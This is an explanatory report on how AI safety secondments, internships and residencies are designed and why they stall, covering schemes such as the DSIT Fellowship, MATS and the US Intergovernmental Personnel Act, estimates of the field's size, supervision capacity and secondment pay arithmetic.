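# Secondments, internships and researcher residencies in AI safety: how they are designed and why they often stall

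## What secondments, internships and residencies are, and why AI safety uses them

Secondments, internships and researcher residencies are placements in which a person works inside an organisation for a fixed time, often with no promise of a job there afterwards. AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, and much of its recruiting happens through placements. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field and concluded that fellowships, a type of placement, seem to be the default way in for researchers. Governments, by contrast, use placements to bring in specialists who already have jobs elsewhere.

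### Three forms of placement

In a secondment, a person works temporarily for another organisation (the host) while remaining employed by their own (the home organisation). The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs a secondment scheme called the DSIT Fellowship. Its 2026/27 round offers mid- and late-career experts twelve months of part-time work in government teams. Applicants must already have an employer, which DSIT reimburses for their time, up to the pay of an equivalent civil servant. As a part-time fellow, Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth joined a government team that analysed AI risks, moved in a reorganisation to what is now the AI Security Institute, and worked on ways to quantify AI harms.

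An internship is a short, closely supervised placement for a student or newcomer. ERA runs research programmes for newcomers, and its *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes Cath Ge-Wang, an Oxford mathematics undergraduate. Ge-Wang worked with two researchers at the AI Security Institute on a set of tests for misaligned behaviour in AI systems, meaning behaviour that the developers did not intend. ERA calls this a fellowship, which is a selective, funded placement of fixed length. Organisers use the word for both undergraduates' placements and those of DSIT's late-career experts.

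In fellowships for newcomers, the money and the supervision often come from different organisations. MATS, a non-profit with one of the best-known programmes, advertised a ten-week fellowship for autumn 2026 with a stipend of $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Many of the mentors work at companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI or at other non-profits such as Redwood Research. So a fellow may take research direction from someone at an AI company that doesn't employ or pay them.

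In a residency, an experienced researcher works inside a host organisation for a set time, largely on their own agenda. Clear examples are scarce in AI safety. The nearest one in a government institute is at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing advanced AI. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the centre's Applied Systems team takes part in the NRC Research Associateship Program, which the National Academies run. Applicants propose their own research project, as in a residency, but many are only a few years past a doctorate and so have less experience than the definition implies.

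| Form | Who employs the person | Who directs the work | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | The home organisation | The host | The home organisation pays the salary, and the host often reimburses part or all of it |
| Internship or newcomers' fellowship | The host, or nobody if the person lives on a stipend | A supervisor at the host, or a mentor from another organisation | The host, or a non-profit programme |
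| Residency | The host, the home organisation or a funding body | Largely the researcher | The host or an outside funder |

The three definitions can overlap because they describe different aspects of a placement. "Secondment" refers to the employment contract, "internship" to the person's experience, and "residency" to the choice of research questions. For example, one DSIT placement, in the Government Office for Science, is for a mid- to late-career social scientist, who is encouraged to develop their own project alongside the team's work. It is formally a secondment, but works like a residency for part of the week. Whatever a scheme is called, its organisers have to decide the contract, the level of experience and the research agenda separately.

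### The hosts

AI companies have the newest models and by far the most computing power. OpenAI's pilot Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, gives external researchers, engineers and practitioners mentors from OpenAI's staff. Non-profit research groups are much smaller. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, had the equivalent of 31 full-time staff, and that Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, had 10. Universities host people through individual research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which also had about 10.

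Government institutes are the newest hosts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies the most capable AI models and the risks they pose. According to its guide for applicants, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, staff get access to several of these models before their release. AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute at that year's Bletchley Park summit, and took its current name in 2025.

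CAISSI, its American counterpart, is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, and is on its third name. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 the White House began a campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes. Federal bodies had to follow. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports how NASA hurried to change its communications and digital systems. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

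The center's official tasks barely changed when it was last renamed. The 2025 statement and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* list the same six in almost the same words. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests their models for capabilities that could threaten national security, above all in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of rival countries and looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign ones. It also helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards, coordinates testing with other agencies, and represents the United States in international work on standards. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). At the end of September 2026, none of its six teams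 was hiring.

### The route into the field

A newcomer usually starts with a university group or an introductory course, then trains at a programme such as ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that safety research needs. A placement comes next, then a job, and after some years in the job the person supervises newcomers. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes into a grid by how ready an applicant should be. The most advanced stage before a job includes MATS, the Anthropic Fellows and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship for technical people, and TechCongress and Horizon (which places people in Washington) for policy people. The author filled in the grid with an AI model's help and calls it "somewhat vibes based", so the exact position of any one programme means little.

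Fellows' paths are less orderly than a ladder, and one placement often leads to another before it leads to a job. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, a programme of mentored research projects, and another 13 who had gone between ERA and the fellowship of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). These counts combine moves in both directions, so they don't show which programme people treat as more advanced. Ge-Wang had already worked with Redwood Research before joining ERA, and had a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lined up for afterwards.

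Internships and newcomers' fellowships help people move from training to a first job. Secondments and residencies bring in people with established careers elsewhere. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) argues that fellowships don't suit this second group, because an established professional would have to resign, take a large pay cut and join a three-month programme with no guarantee of stable work afterwards. A secondment removes most of that objection because the professional can return to their old job. It may also ease the field's shortage of supervisors, if the seconded expert has time to guide others.

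### How large the field is

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the usual figure of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The author searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated the staff of each. The search produced a list of 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. For the non-technical ones, the author also had to guess what share of the staff worked on AI safety. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* reproduces an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which was also about 400, with a 90 per cent range from 200 to 1,000. The other estimates are probably about as uncertain.

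The 2025 figure overcounts some groups and misses others. A reader from a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research, a non-profit, is in the technical list twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. An academic objected that many people do safety research at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, and expected this omission to outweigh the overcounting. The author agreed that the analysis counts people at AI safety organisations, so it seems best to read the figure as covering only the part of the field that uses that label.

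In a newer count that covers only companies, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimated in March 2026 that four AI companies had about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4 per cent of their combined workforce. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The 2025 analysis had counted only 25 at OpenAI, 15 in technical work and 10 in governance. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 175 safety staff in about six months, so most of the difference probably comes from how each author defined "safety".

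Zurek, the main source for how many people pass through placements, expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026. This was Zurek's own count, unpublished at the time. Zurek also identified 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships and guessed that the number of people finishing them each year was in the mid-hundreds. Fellows often move from one programme to the next, so the research count includes some people twice if it adds up the graduates of each programme.

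Even so, far more fellows finish each year than there are new jobs. The 2025 analysis fitted a growth rate of 21 per cent a year to the technical workforce. From a base of 620, that means about 130 additional posts a year, against some 2,000 finishing fellows. Departures also create openings, and the uncounted employers hire too. But even if these brought the total to 650, five times as many, there would still be too few openings for most fellows. A placement scheme for newcomers therefore can't assume that the people it trains will find jobs in the field.

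### Why governments borrow experts as well as hiring them

AISI says it exists because responsible action on AI "requires technical expertise about AI to be available in the heart of government". To hire technical staff, it pays an allowance on top of the civil-service salary and can sponsor visas. But hiring reaches only people willing to leave their present job. A professor with a laboratory, or an engineer halfway through a career in industry, may give a government a year of part-time work but would never apply for a permanent post.

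Some needs are also too narrow or too brief for a permanent post. DSIT wanted a secondee with practical experience of large computing systems to advise on designing and buying public AI supercomputers, part of a programme worth up to £2 billion by 2030. Its copyright team wanted an AI expert to explain what autonomous AI agents could mean for copyright law. Each team needs the knowledge badly for a while, but a copyright team probably wouldn't have enough work for an AI scientist's whole career.

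DSIT reimburses an expert's home organisation only up to civil-service rates, so the organisation covers the difference if the expert earns more. In return, DSIT offers it an employee who comes back with government contacts and an understanding of how officials make policy. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, some non-profits and other governments.

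The drawback is that borrowed staff leave and take what they have learned with them. An institute that has to test each new model needs permanent staff who remember how they tested the last one. Borrowing works best as an addition to that permanent staff, and AISI uses secondees and consultants this way, alongside its full-time employees.

### Four ways a scheme can stall

People who run or fund placements often say that a scheme has stalled, which can mean any of four different failures. A scheme that avoids one can still fail at the next.

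- The scheme never opens. Suppose a ministry announces a secondment programme, a spending freeze follows, and no call for applications ever appears.
- It fills few of its places. Zurek found that many research fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, in a field where many programmes accept under 3 per cent of applicants.
- It places people who cannot do useful work. Suppose a researcher joins a government institute for six months and spends four of them waiting for permission to see the model they came to test.
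- It ends without jobs or renewal. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* names the Lateral Workshop as perhaps the only entry route designed for mid-career people. As far as the author knew, it had never run before and might never run again.

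## Finding out which people are missing

A scheme can fill every place and train its people well, yet lead to no jobs because employers already had enough people of that kind. This mistake is easy to make in AI safety because newcomers apply in large numbers. A scheme for them looks successful from the start, while the people hosts can't find may never see the advertisement. The designer has to learn which kind of person the hosts lack before choosing a contract or a stipend.

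### What employers told MATS Research

The most detailed account of employers' needs comes from MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for it. They came from AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders.

Their main complaint was a lack of senior people who can supervise. Each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the guidance gets worse, even when there is money to hire more. Employers without time to train anyone therefore look for people who need little supervision, and turn away promising juniors.

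The lack of supervisors also affects how employers choose whom to hire. A bad hire takes up supervision time they can't spare, so they want to hear from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate. Employers valued such a reference more than credentials, interviews or publications. They gave little weight to professors' letters, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A placement can therefore give a newcomer a reference as well as experience, although some employers found three months too short to judge a person's independence. If nobody in the field knows the host, as with a ministry new to the subject, the newcomer can still gain experience, but the reference probably won't be worth much.

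A few large organisations had enough senior staff to grow, but internal headcount rules kept them from hiring. AI companies also need engineers to build safety methods into their products. They mostly fill these implementation jobs from their own engineering staff, who already know the systems, so an outside fellowship is unlikely to lead to one.

In policy and governance, interviewees thought the biggest gap among candidates was first-hand experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. Interviewees thought people learn much of this only by working in government or with a mentor from it. Teichman spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work, so there is less evidence for this finding.

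MATS Research describes the result as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. Twenty-three interviews can show that a problem exists and how it works, but not how common it is or whether one shortage is worse than another. MATS Research also has an interest in the findings, because interviewees said they valued mentored newcomers with references, which its own programme supplies. The reported shortage of supervisors is somewhat more believable because it is an awkward finding for an organisation that trains juniors.

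### Calculating supervision capacity

A hypothetical research group has six senior researchers, each able to guide two less experienced people well, so its supervision capacity is 12. They already guide eight, which leaves four places.

If the group accepts four people, its acceptance rate is one in ten when 40 apply and one in a hundred when 400 apply. The larger pool may contain four better people, but reading the extra 360 applications at ten minutes each takes 60 hours, and the same senior researchers may do some of that reading.

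Money matters only up to a point. Suppose that n senior researchers can each guide k people, that they already guide g people in total, and that the scheme can pay m stipends. The number of new places P is the smaller of the free supervision and the stipends:

P = min(nk − g, m)

The group in the example can take two people with two stipends, and a funder who pays for two more doubles the intake. A fifth stipend doesn't increase it further, because the group has time to guide only four people. If the funding covers ten stipends, the group must either leave six unspent or take six people it has no time to guide.

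One more supervisor raises the number of free places from four to six, provided there are stipends for the extra two. If one of the six supervisors resigns, the number falls from four to two, so a single departure can halve the intake of a scheme that looks secure.

The group could also ask each senior researcher to guide three people. That would give 18 − 8 = 10 places, but the interviewees warned against doing this. Hiring a research manager is safer. A research manager keeps projects on schedule and helps researchers develop, without necessarily setting the scientific direction. If this lets two of the senior researchers each guide a third person, the group gains two places, as many as it would gain by adding a seventh senior researcher.

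Real capacity is usually lower than such a total, because supervisors specialise. A free place with someone who studies the inner workings of AI models is of little use to a newcomer who wants to work on biological risks. The designer should ask each supervisor separately.

### The published evidence, role by role

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the review from late April 2026, also draws on Zurek's conversations with people in the field and sorts its findings by type of role. It is the broadest review available, but Zurek had been in AI safety for only four months at the time and asked more experienced people to comment on it.

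Like MATS Research, Zurek found plenty of junior technical researchers but too few senior ones. Zurek's review relies heavily on the MATS interviews here, so the two findings are not independent. Zurek added that research managers are particularly hard to find, and that people can learn to manage research well without being great researchers. Zurek also identified a shortage in information security. AI companies asked for security skills in nearly half of their openings on one well-known job board, but very few programmes train people in them. Zurek was unsure how demand would change as AI models get better at cybersecurity.

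Zurek felt least certain about policy and governance. The most thorough public account of what employers in this area want dates from 2023. Newer, unpublished data suggested a need for people who understand both the technology and policy, and for experienced political operators.

There is better evidence on grantmakers, who decide which projects a foundation funds. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, and that together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some grantmakers report leaving promising projects unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. People disagree about how much experience the job requires. Careers advisers tend to describe it as a later career step, but one former grantmaker started straight after graduate school, and another has written that even junior people can help.

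There is only anecdotal evidence of a shortage of leaders and founders. Zurek suspects one, but found no solid data and no incubator that had reported too few promising founders. A shortage would be hard to see from outside because researchers may take over management out of duty, leaving no visible vacancy.

For grantmaking, this information comes mainly from staff of Coefficient Giving, the foundation that probably supplies well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety. For the other roles, it comes mainly from MATS. Zurek found almost nothing public on hiring needs at policy organisations. A government that wants to set up a placement scheme therefore has the least information about policy staff, the people it knows best how to use, and will have to ask its own departments whom they need.

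### Generalists and people in mid-career

Generalists run operations, programmes and research projects rather than doing the research. Several people who hire them say that a vacancy attracts hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the requirements. According to Zurek, who also interviewed five senior operations professionals, employers looking for senior operations staff usually have to choose between juniors who care about the mission and experienced people who don't. They can hire from outside the field for finance or law, but they usually want programme managers who already know it.

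Training for non-research roles is scarce. In 2026 the organisers of a new three-month programme for generalists counted about seven fellowships for these roles, with some 300 fellows a year. They counted about 20 for research, which train many times that number. They had also talked to around 30 senior leaders. In the organisers' experience, a research post drew dozens of qualified applicants and a non-research post drew between none and five. The applicant figures are anecdotal, and the organisers published all these figures while recruiting for their own programme.

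Two people who were trying to move into the field studied this question in 2026. They wrote to about 20 organisations and got seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from organisations that work on governance or that recruit and train people for the field. They found that personal connections were the most reliable way into generalist jobs. One small research organisation, which had just filled its vacancy through a referral, reported no shortage. An employer with good contacts can therefore fail to notice a shortage across the field.

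A second round added 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. Some employers had trouble assessing careers from outside the field, and one applicant with about fifteen years in digital products found that organisations couldn't say how they would use those skills. Most of the professionals volunteered after reading the first article, and people with a bad experience were probably more likely to volunteer. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how an experienced person can get stuck, but not of how often it happens.

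*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, an opinion piece with no sample, estimates that such people need perhaps a week of reading and a weekend workshop before becoming useful. Its author points to Praxis, an event whose organisers picked champion debaters from competition results, invited them to two days of talks, and then helped those who were interested apply for programmes. The author would like similar events for mathematicians, physicists and communications staff, followed by grants to pay for the career change. One reader replied that the difficulty of getting in may be useful because it selects for commitment, but admitted that family duties would also stop some committed people.

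Nobody seems to have tested the one-week estimate. A secondment would be a quick way to test it, because a host can see within a month or two whether a manager from another industry has learned enough.

People with experience of building a field may also be easier to find than employers think. When Zurek wrote that almost no groups outside AI safety offer such candidates, a reader objected that the environmental and labour movements have been building fields for decades. Zurek accepted that these people exist but knew of no obvious place to recruit them. A placement scheme could ask particular organisations to lend someone, which an employer with a single vacancy is unlikely to do.

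### Whether the field still needs newcomers

The shortage of senior people has led to a dispute about whether to keep training newcomers. One reason to do so is that the field can only develop its own supervisors from today's juniors. But AI is taking over the tasks on which juniors used to learn, and the employers MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Technical employers still preferred researchers who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, but most expected people who can invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

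AI models have taken on much more research work since those interviews. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February (reported in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used ratings from its own models to produce these numbers, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but the increase is hard to doubt.

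Outside evaluators also found a large effect. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with about 80 per cent of the speed-up tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

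For newcomers, how AI speeds up the work matters more than how much. According to a summary of the assessment by Globaia, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. People still have to decide what to try and judge the results. The employers in the MATS interviews thought senior engineers do this far better than juniors. Juniors often accept poorly designed code from an AI model, which someone then has to rewrite.

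Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. It found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while the AI model made most of the decisions about how to do it. The model did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If a senior researcher can get a day's programming from an AI model with a good instruction, handing the task to a junior researcher mostly slows the senior down, and the junior then misses the practice through which the senior learned.

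One answer is to train newcomers in research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones. But taste may also become less scarce. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described an experiment from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a large part of taste, but it is narrower than choosing a research agenda, and the experiment covers only one company.

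The case for training newcomers is that without it, a field will later lack experienced people. *AI, Talent, and the Future of Animal Advocacy* (Balderson, 2026) describes how AI could cause this shortage in animal advocacy. If AI weakens the economic case for junior jobs, organisations will offer fewer of them and later have fewer experienced people to promote. They will then depend on hiring from other sectors, and on fellowships and volunteering to give beginners the experience that jobs once gave. The same could happen in AI safety, where experienced people are already scarce. On this view, placements for newcomers become more important as entry-level jobs disappear, because no single employer has a reason to pay for the training.

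The strength of this argument depends on how long people will be needed to do safety research. Suppose, again as an invented example, that the research group fills its four places for a year, and that one of the four people becomes a supervisor four years after starting. That person can guide two people a year, so the group recovers the four places it used after six years. Someone who expects the work to last for decades would consider that worthwhile, but someone who expects AI to do most safety research by 2029 would rather supervise people who can contribute now.

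None of the 2026 evidence shows how many junior safety researchers employers hired or turned away because of AI, so the dispute remains open. Still, the two-to-five-year forecast was made before most of the rise in AI-led work at Anthropic, and it may well have been too slow. A scheme that opens in 2027 probably shouldn't train newcomers mainly to run experiments someone else designed. It could select people who check AI-produced work well, or teach what is hard to learn from a model, such as how a particular ministry reaches a decision. Zurek still thought new research programmes worthwhile if they recruit more senior people or train for roles employers can't fill.

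### Choosing a placement for the shortage

| Who is missing | Placement that could help | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers who can supervise | A residency, or a secondment from a university or company | Hours reserved for guiding newcomers |
| Research managers | A secondment of an experienced project or laboratory manager | A senior researcher who remains in charge of the science |
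| Information-security specialists | A secondment from a security company or another public body | Early access to the host's systems |
| Policy staff who know both AI and government | A newcomers' fellowship in a government office, or a part-time secondment of a technical expert | Work on real decisions alongside officials |
| Heads of operations and other senior generalists | A secondment from another industry or a large charity | A host willing to teach the context |
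| Grantmakers | A part-time secondment to a foundation | Rules about grants to the home organisation |
| Future supervisors | An internship or newcomers' fellowship | Free supervision capacity now |

No placement on this list produces a senior person quickly. A secondment only moves one between organisations. If a government institute borrows a supervisor from a safety non-profit, guidance shifts from the non-profit's newcomers to the institute's. The field gains when the person comes from outside it, such as from a university department that works on software security. There is too little evidence to recommend any form of placement for leaders and founders.

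Much of the published evidence comes from organisations that run programmes, so a designer should check it against hosts' own records of how many applicants for recent vacancies met the requirements and how long each post stayed empty. If hardly anyone qualified, the host lacks people, and a placement that trains or borrows them may help. If many qualified and the host still hired nobody, it more likely lacks supervisors or approved posts, and more applicants won't change that. Hosts also have reasons to exaggerate their need for fellows, because a fellow whose stipend someone else pays looks free. It is better to ask which senior person will supervise the fellow, and for how many hours a week.

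## Arranging a secondment: legal basis, pay and length

A government institute may take months to agree terms with an employer even when it knows which supervisor or policy expert it wants to borrow. The institute, the employer and the expert have to settle the legal basis of the secondment, who employs and pays the expert, how many days a week the work takes, how long it lasts and what happens afterwards. It helps to take these questions in that order, because the law determines who can lend staff, and the pay terms largely determine which employers are willing to.

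### The legal basis in the United Kingdom

British law requires the civil service to choose its staff on merit, through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, allows secondments as an exception. Under its *Recruitment Principles 2018*, a department can usually bring in a secondee for up to two years on its own authority. The department needs the Commission's approval for a longer placement, or for a new one within 12 months of the last.

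The department also needs approval if the secondee earns as much as a director, the second level of the senior civil service. The minimum salary for directors was £88,000 in March 2018 and has probably risen since. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024) describes a scheme that brings technologists into government and requires applicants to state whether they earn more than £97,000.

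Many AI specialists earn more than the threshold. It applies pro rata, so someone on a full-time salary of £140,000 is still above it when working two days a week. The threshold also applies when the home organisation pays the whole salary, so the department still has to ask the Commission.

The Civil Service Commission received 403 requests for exceptions in 2023–24, 55 per cent of them for secondments, according to its *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024). Secondments were less common among the 550 exceptions that departments approved themselves in July and August 2024. Most common were temporary appointments, partly because they include summer interns, followed by government employment programmes. Departments therefore seem to use secondments mainly for senior, highly paid or long appointments.

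In one of the review's examples, which is close to AI safety work, a department needed a systems engineer who could run untrusted code in isolation from other systems. Its own staff lacked the skill and it couldn't match industry salaries, so it borrowed someone for a short time.

The Commission wants departments to record why they couldn't hold an open competition, how they found the person, why the placement needs its proposed length, and who will do the work afterwards. A host that can't say who will do the work afterwards probably needs a permanent employee. The Commission found that some departments had taken the full two years without explaining why they couldn't hold a competition sooner.

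### The legal basis in the United States

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets the head of a federal agency arrange an assignment through a written agreement with the home organisation and the employee, without a competition. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses public records and interviews with officials to trace how agencies have applied the act. Congress wanted the act to strengthen state and local governments, and in the early 1970s most assignees were federal staff on loan to them. Agencies later used it mostly to bring people in.

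The organisations that can lend staff are state, local and tribal governments, universities, some non-profits, and federally funded research centres. Eligible non-profits include those that work on public management, so a small AI safety group can't assume it qualifies. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The agency or the home organisation can end it at any time, and it ends automatically if the person loses their job at the home organisation.

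An assignment can be an appointment or a detail. In an appointment, the person fills a federal post at federal pay. In a detail, which is much more common, the person stays on the home payroll, and the agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost. A professor in a well-paid field can therefore work for an agency that could not match their salary. People on detail may also not count toward the agency's limit on employees, which helps an agency that has no approved posts to fill.

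Some agencies use assignees as regular staff. At the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, they made up 12.3 per cent of full-time-equivalent staff in 2022. At DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, about half the staff were on such rotations. Assignees have also temporarily run the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and headed the National AI Initiative. Others work on single projects, often part time. The Internal Revenue Service, for example, gives outside researchers access to tax records for joint studies.

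A new office can use the IPA to start work before it has money for staff. The Obama administration's behavioural science team began entirely with assignees, before it had funding from Congress. CAISSI, the US testing centre known as CAISI until autumn 2026, has a small budget and could borrow university researchers in the same way if their universities would pay part of their salaries.

An agency that borrows a senior researcher to relieve a shortage of supervisors should first check its own rules, because Cui and colleagues found that some agencies let staff on detail supervise federal employees and others forbid it. According to the federal personnel office, these staff can lead projects and assign work but can't carry out annual performance reviews. Within that limit, the borrowed researcher can guide the science while a permanent employee remains the line manager.

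### Why AI company staff usually need another route

Companies cannot lend staff to the government under the IPA. An engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI who wants to spend a year at CAISI would normally have to leave the company, or take leave from it if the ethics rules allow, and get a government appointment. Fixed-term schemes for technologists, such as the US Tech Force, are one way to get an appointment. The company can instead work with the agency under a contract or research agreement. That may be enough for a joint test of one model, but the engineer still works for the company, so the agency doesn't gain a member of staff.

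The exclusion keeps out many of the people who know the newest models best. It also spares CAISSI the awkwardness of borrowing staff from companies whose models it tests.

A bill before Congress would let companies lend staff to one agency, NASA, while continuing to pay them (congress.wiki, 2026). The borrowed staff couldn't do inherently governmental work, which broadly means decisions that commit the government. Andy Kim introduced the bill in January 2026, and the site lists no progress since then.

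The British exception for secondments has no general bar on companies. Andy Harrison of QinetiQ, a defence technology company, joined DSIT's data protection policy team as a fellow after 30 years of helping organisations use data and AI.

### The employer, and whom the DSIT Fellowship shuts out

A secondment scheme can only take people who have an employer, because the home organisation continues to employ them during the secondment. DSIT adds several conditions for its 2026/27 fellowship.

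| Rule | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|
| An employment contract, with pay through PAYE, the British payroll tax system | Consultants who own their company and take dividends, independent researchers on grants or stipends, and people between jobs |
| An employer in the UK, and the right to work there | Staff whose only employer is abroad, such as an American non-profit |
| Direct affiliation with one of nine partner bodies | Specialists without a link to any of the nine |
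| Part-time work only | People whose employer could release them only for a full-time placement |
| For people near retirement, a retirement date after the placement ends | People who plan to retire during the year |

The affiliation rule probably excludes the most AI safety specialists. The nine partner bodies include the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering, the British Computer Society and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. None of the nine is an AI safety organisation. DSIT gives award holders and fellows as examples of affiliated people. A professor with a national fellowship qualifies easily, but someone who has spent six years testing AI models at a small non-profit may have no such link. The rule means DSIT has less checking of applicants' standing to do, but it favours established disciplines over AI safety, which is too young to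 have many academy fellows.

Applicants don't need British citizenship, and people who already work part time can apply. DSIT asks for mid- to late-career professionals, but several teams welcome applicants at any career stage. Hosts choose fellows partly through informal matching conversations, then design the placement with them.

A placement inside AISI may also be hard to get through this scheme. DSIT listed 33 placements for 2026/27, eight of them under AI, and none of those eight is inside AISI. The closest is in the Government Office for Science, where a fellow will advise on the capabilities of the most advanced AI and contribute to AISI-led work on preparedness.

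Similar schemes have different eligibility rules, so they exclude different people. The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* offered a year in a DSIT team, in partnership with Meta, to people whose employment contract would outlast the fellowship. That rules out a postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends in month ten, even if the university expects to renew it. The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships Scheme 2024-25, Route B* included a placement at AISI, one of up to six in that round. Only early- and mid-career researchers in the humanities and social sciences at British universities or independent research organisations could apply, which excluded computer scientists and company employees.

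A designer who wants people from AI safety non-profits should therefore drop the affiliation rule or add a body they can belong to. Independent researchers need a different arrangement, such as a fixed-term government contract or employment by a university before the secondment.

### Who pays

The home and host organisations can negotiate how to split the secondee's salary. Civil Service Careers' *GovXchange programme hosting a secondee*, which covers exchanges between central and local government, recommends that the home organisation keep paying the salary and the host reimburse it, but the two can also agree on partial reimbursement or none. The secondee then usually counts towards the home organisation's headcount, so a British department can gain a worker without using up a post, much as an American agency can with a detailed employee.

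A host can pay more than the secondee's salary. Government Digital and Data applies value added tax to reimbursed pay because the host is treated as buying a service. At the standard rate of 20 per cent, a host reimbursing £30,000 pays £36,000, and the home organisation passes the extra £6,000 to the tax authority.

Many hosts cap the salary they will cover. DSIT pays up to the equivalent civil-service pay band, and the Turing scheme reimbursed actual salary up to £85,000 a year. In the United States, the General Services Administration pays universities $175,000 a year for a senior academic and $125,000 for a junior one. Cui and colleagues convert this to between $62 and $88 an hour, against an average of $239 for contractors doing similar evaluation work. The contractor's rate also covers the firm's overheads and profit, but the gap is large enough that an agency could raise its cap considerably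 and still save money.

### How the pay gap arises

Suppose an employee costs the home organisation £180,000 a year. The employee spends two days a week, or 40 per cent of the working week, with a government host, which reimburses at a full-time rate of £75,000 a year. Over a year, the employee's time at the host costs the home organisation 0.4 × £180,000 = £72,000. The host pays back 0.4 × £75,000 = £30,000, and the home organisation covers the remaining £42,000.

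More generally, let C be the yearly cost of the employee, R the full-time rate at which the host reimburses, and s the share of the week spent at the host. If C is higher than R, the yearly loss L is:

L = s × (C − R)

If C is lower than R, the host reimburses the actual cost and there is no loss. The table applies the same £75,000 rate and two-day week to four invented employees.

| Employee's yearly cost | Cost of two days a week | Reimbursement | Home organisation's loss |
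|---|---|---|---|
| £70,000 | £28,000 | £28,000 | £0 |
| £90,000 | £36,000 | £30,000 | £6,000 |
| £180,000 | £72,000 | £30,000 | £42,000 |
| £400,000 | £160,000 | £30,000 | £130,000 |

DSIT advertises the fellowship to employers as a "zero-cost" form of professional development. This is roughly true for a university that pays about civil-service rates, but not for the employers in the last two rows.

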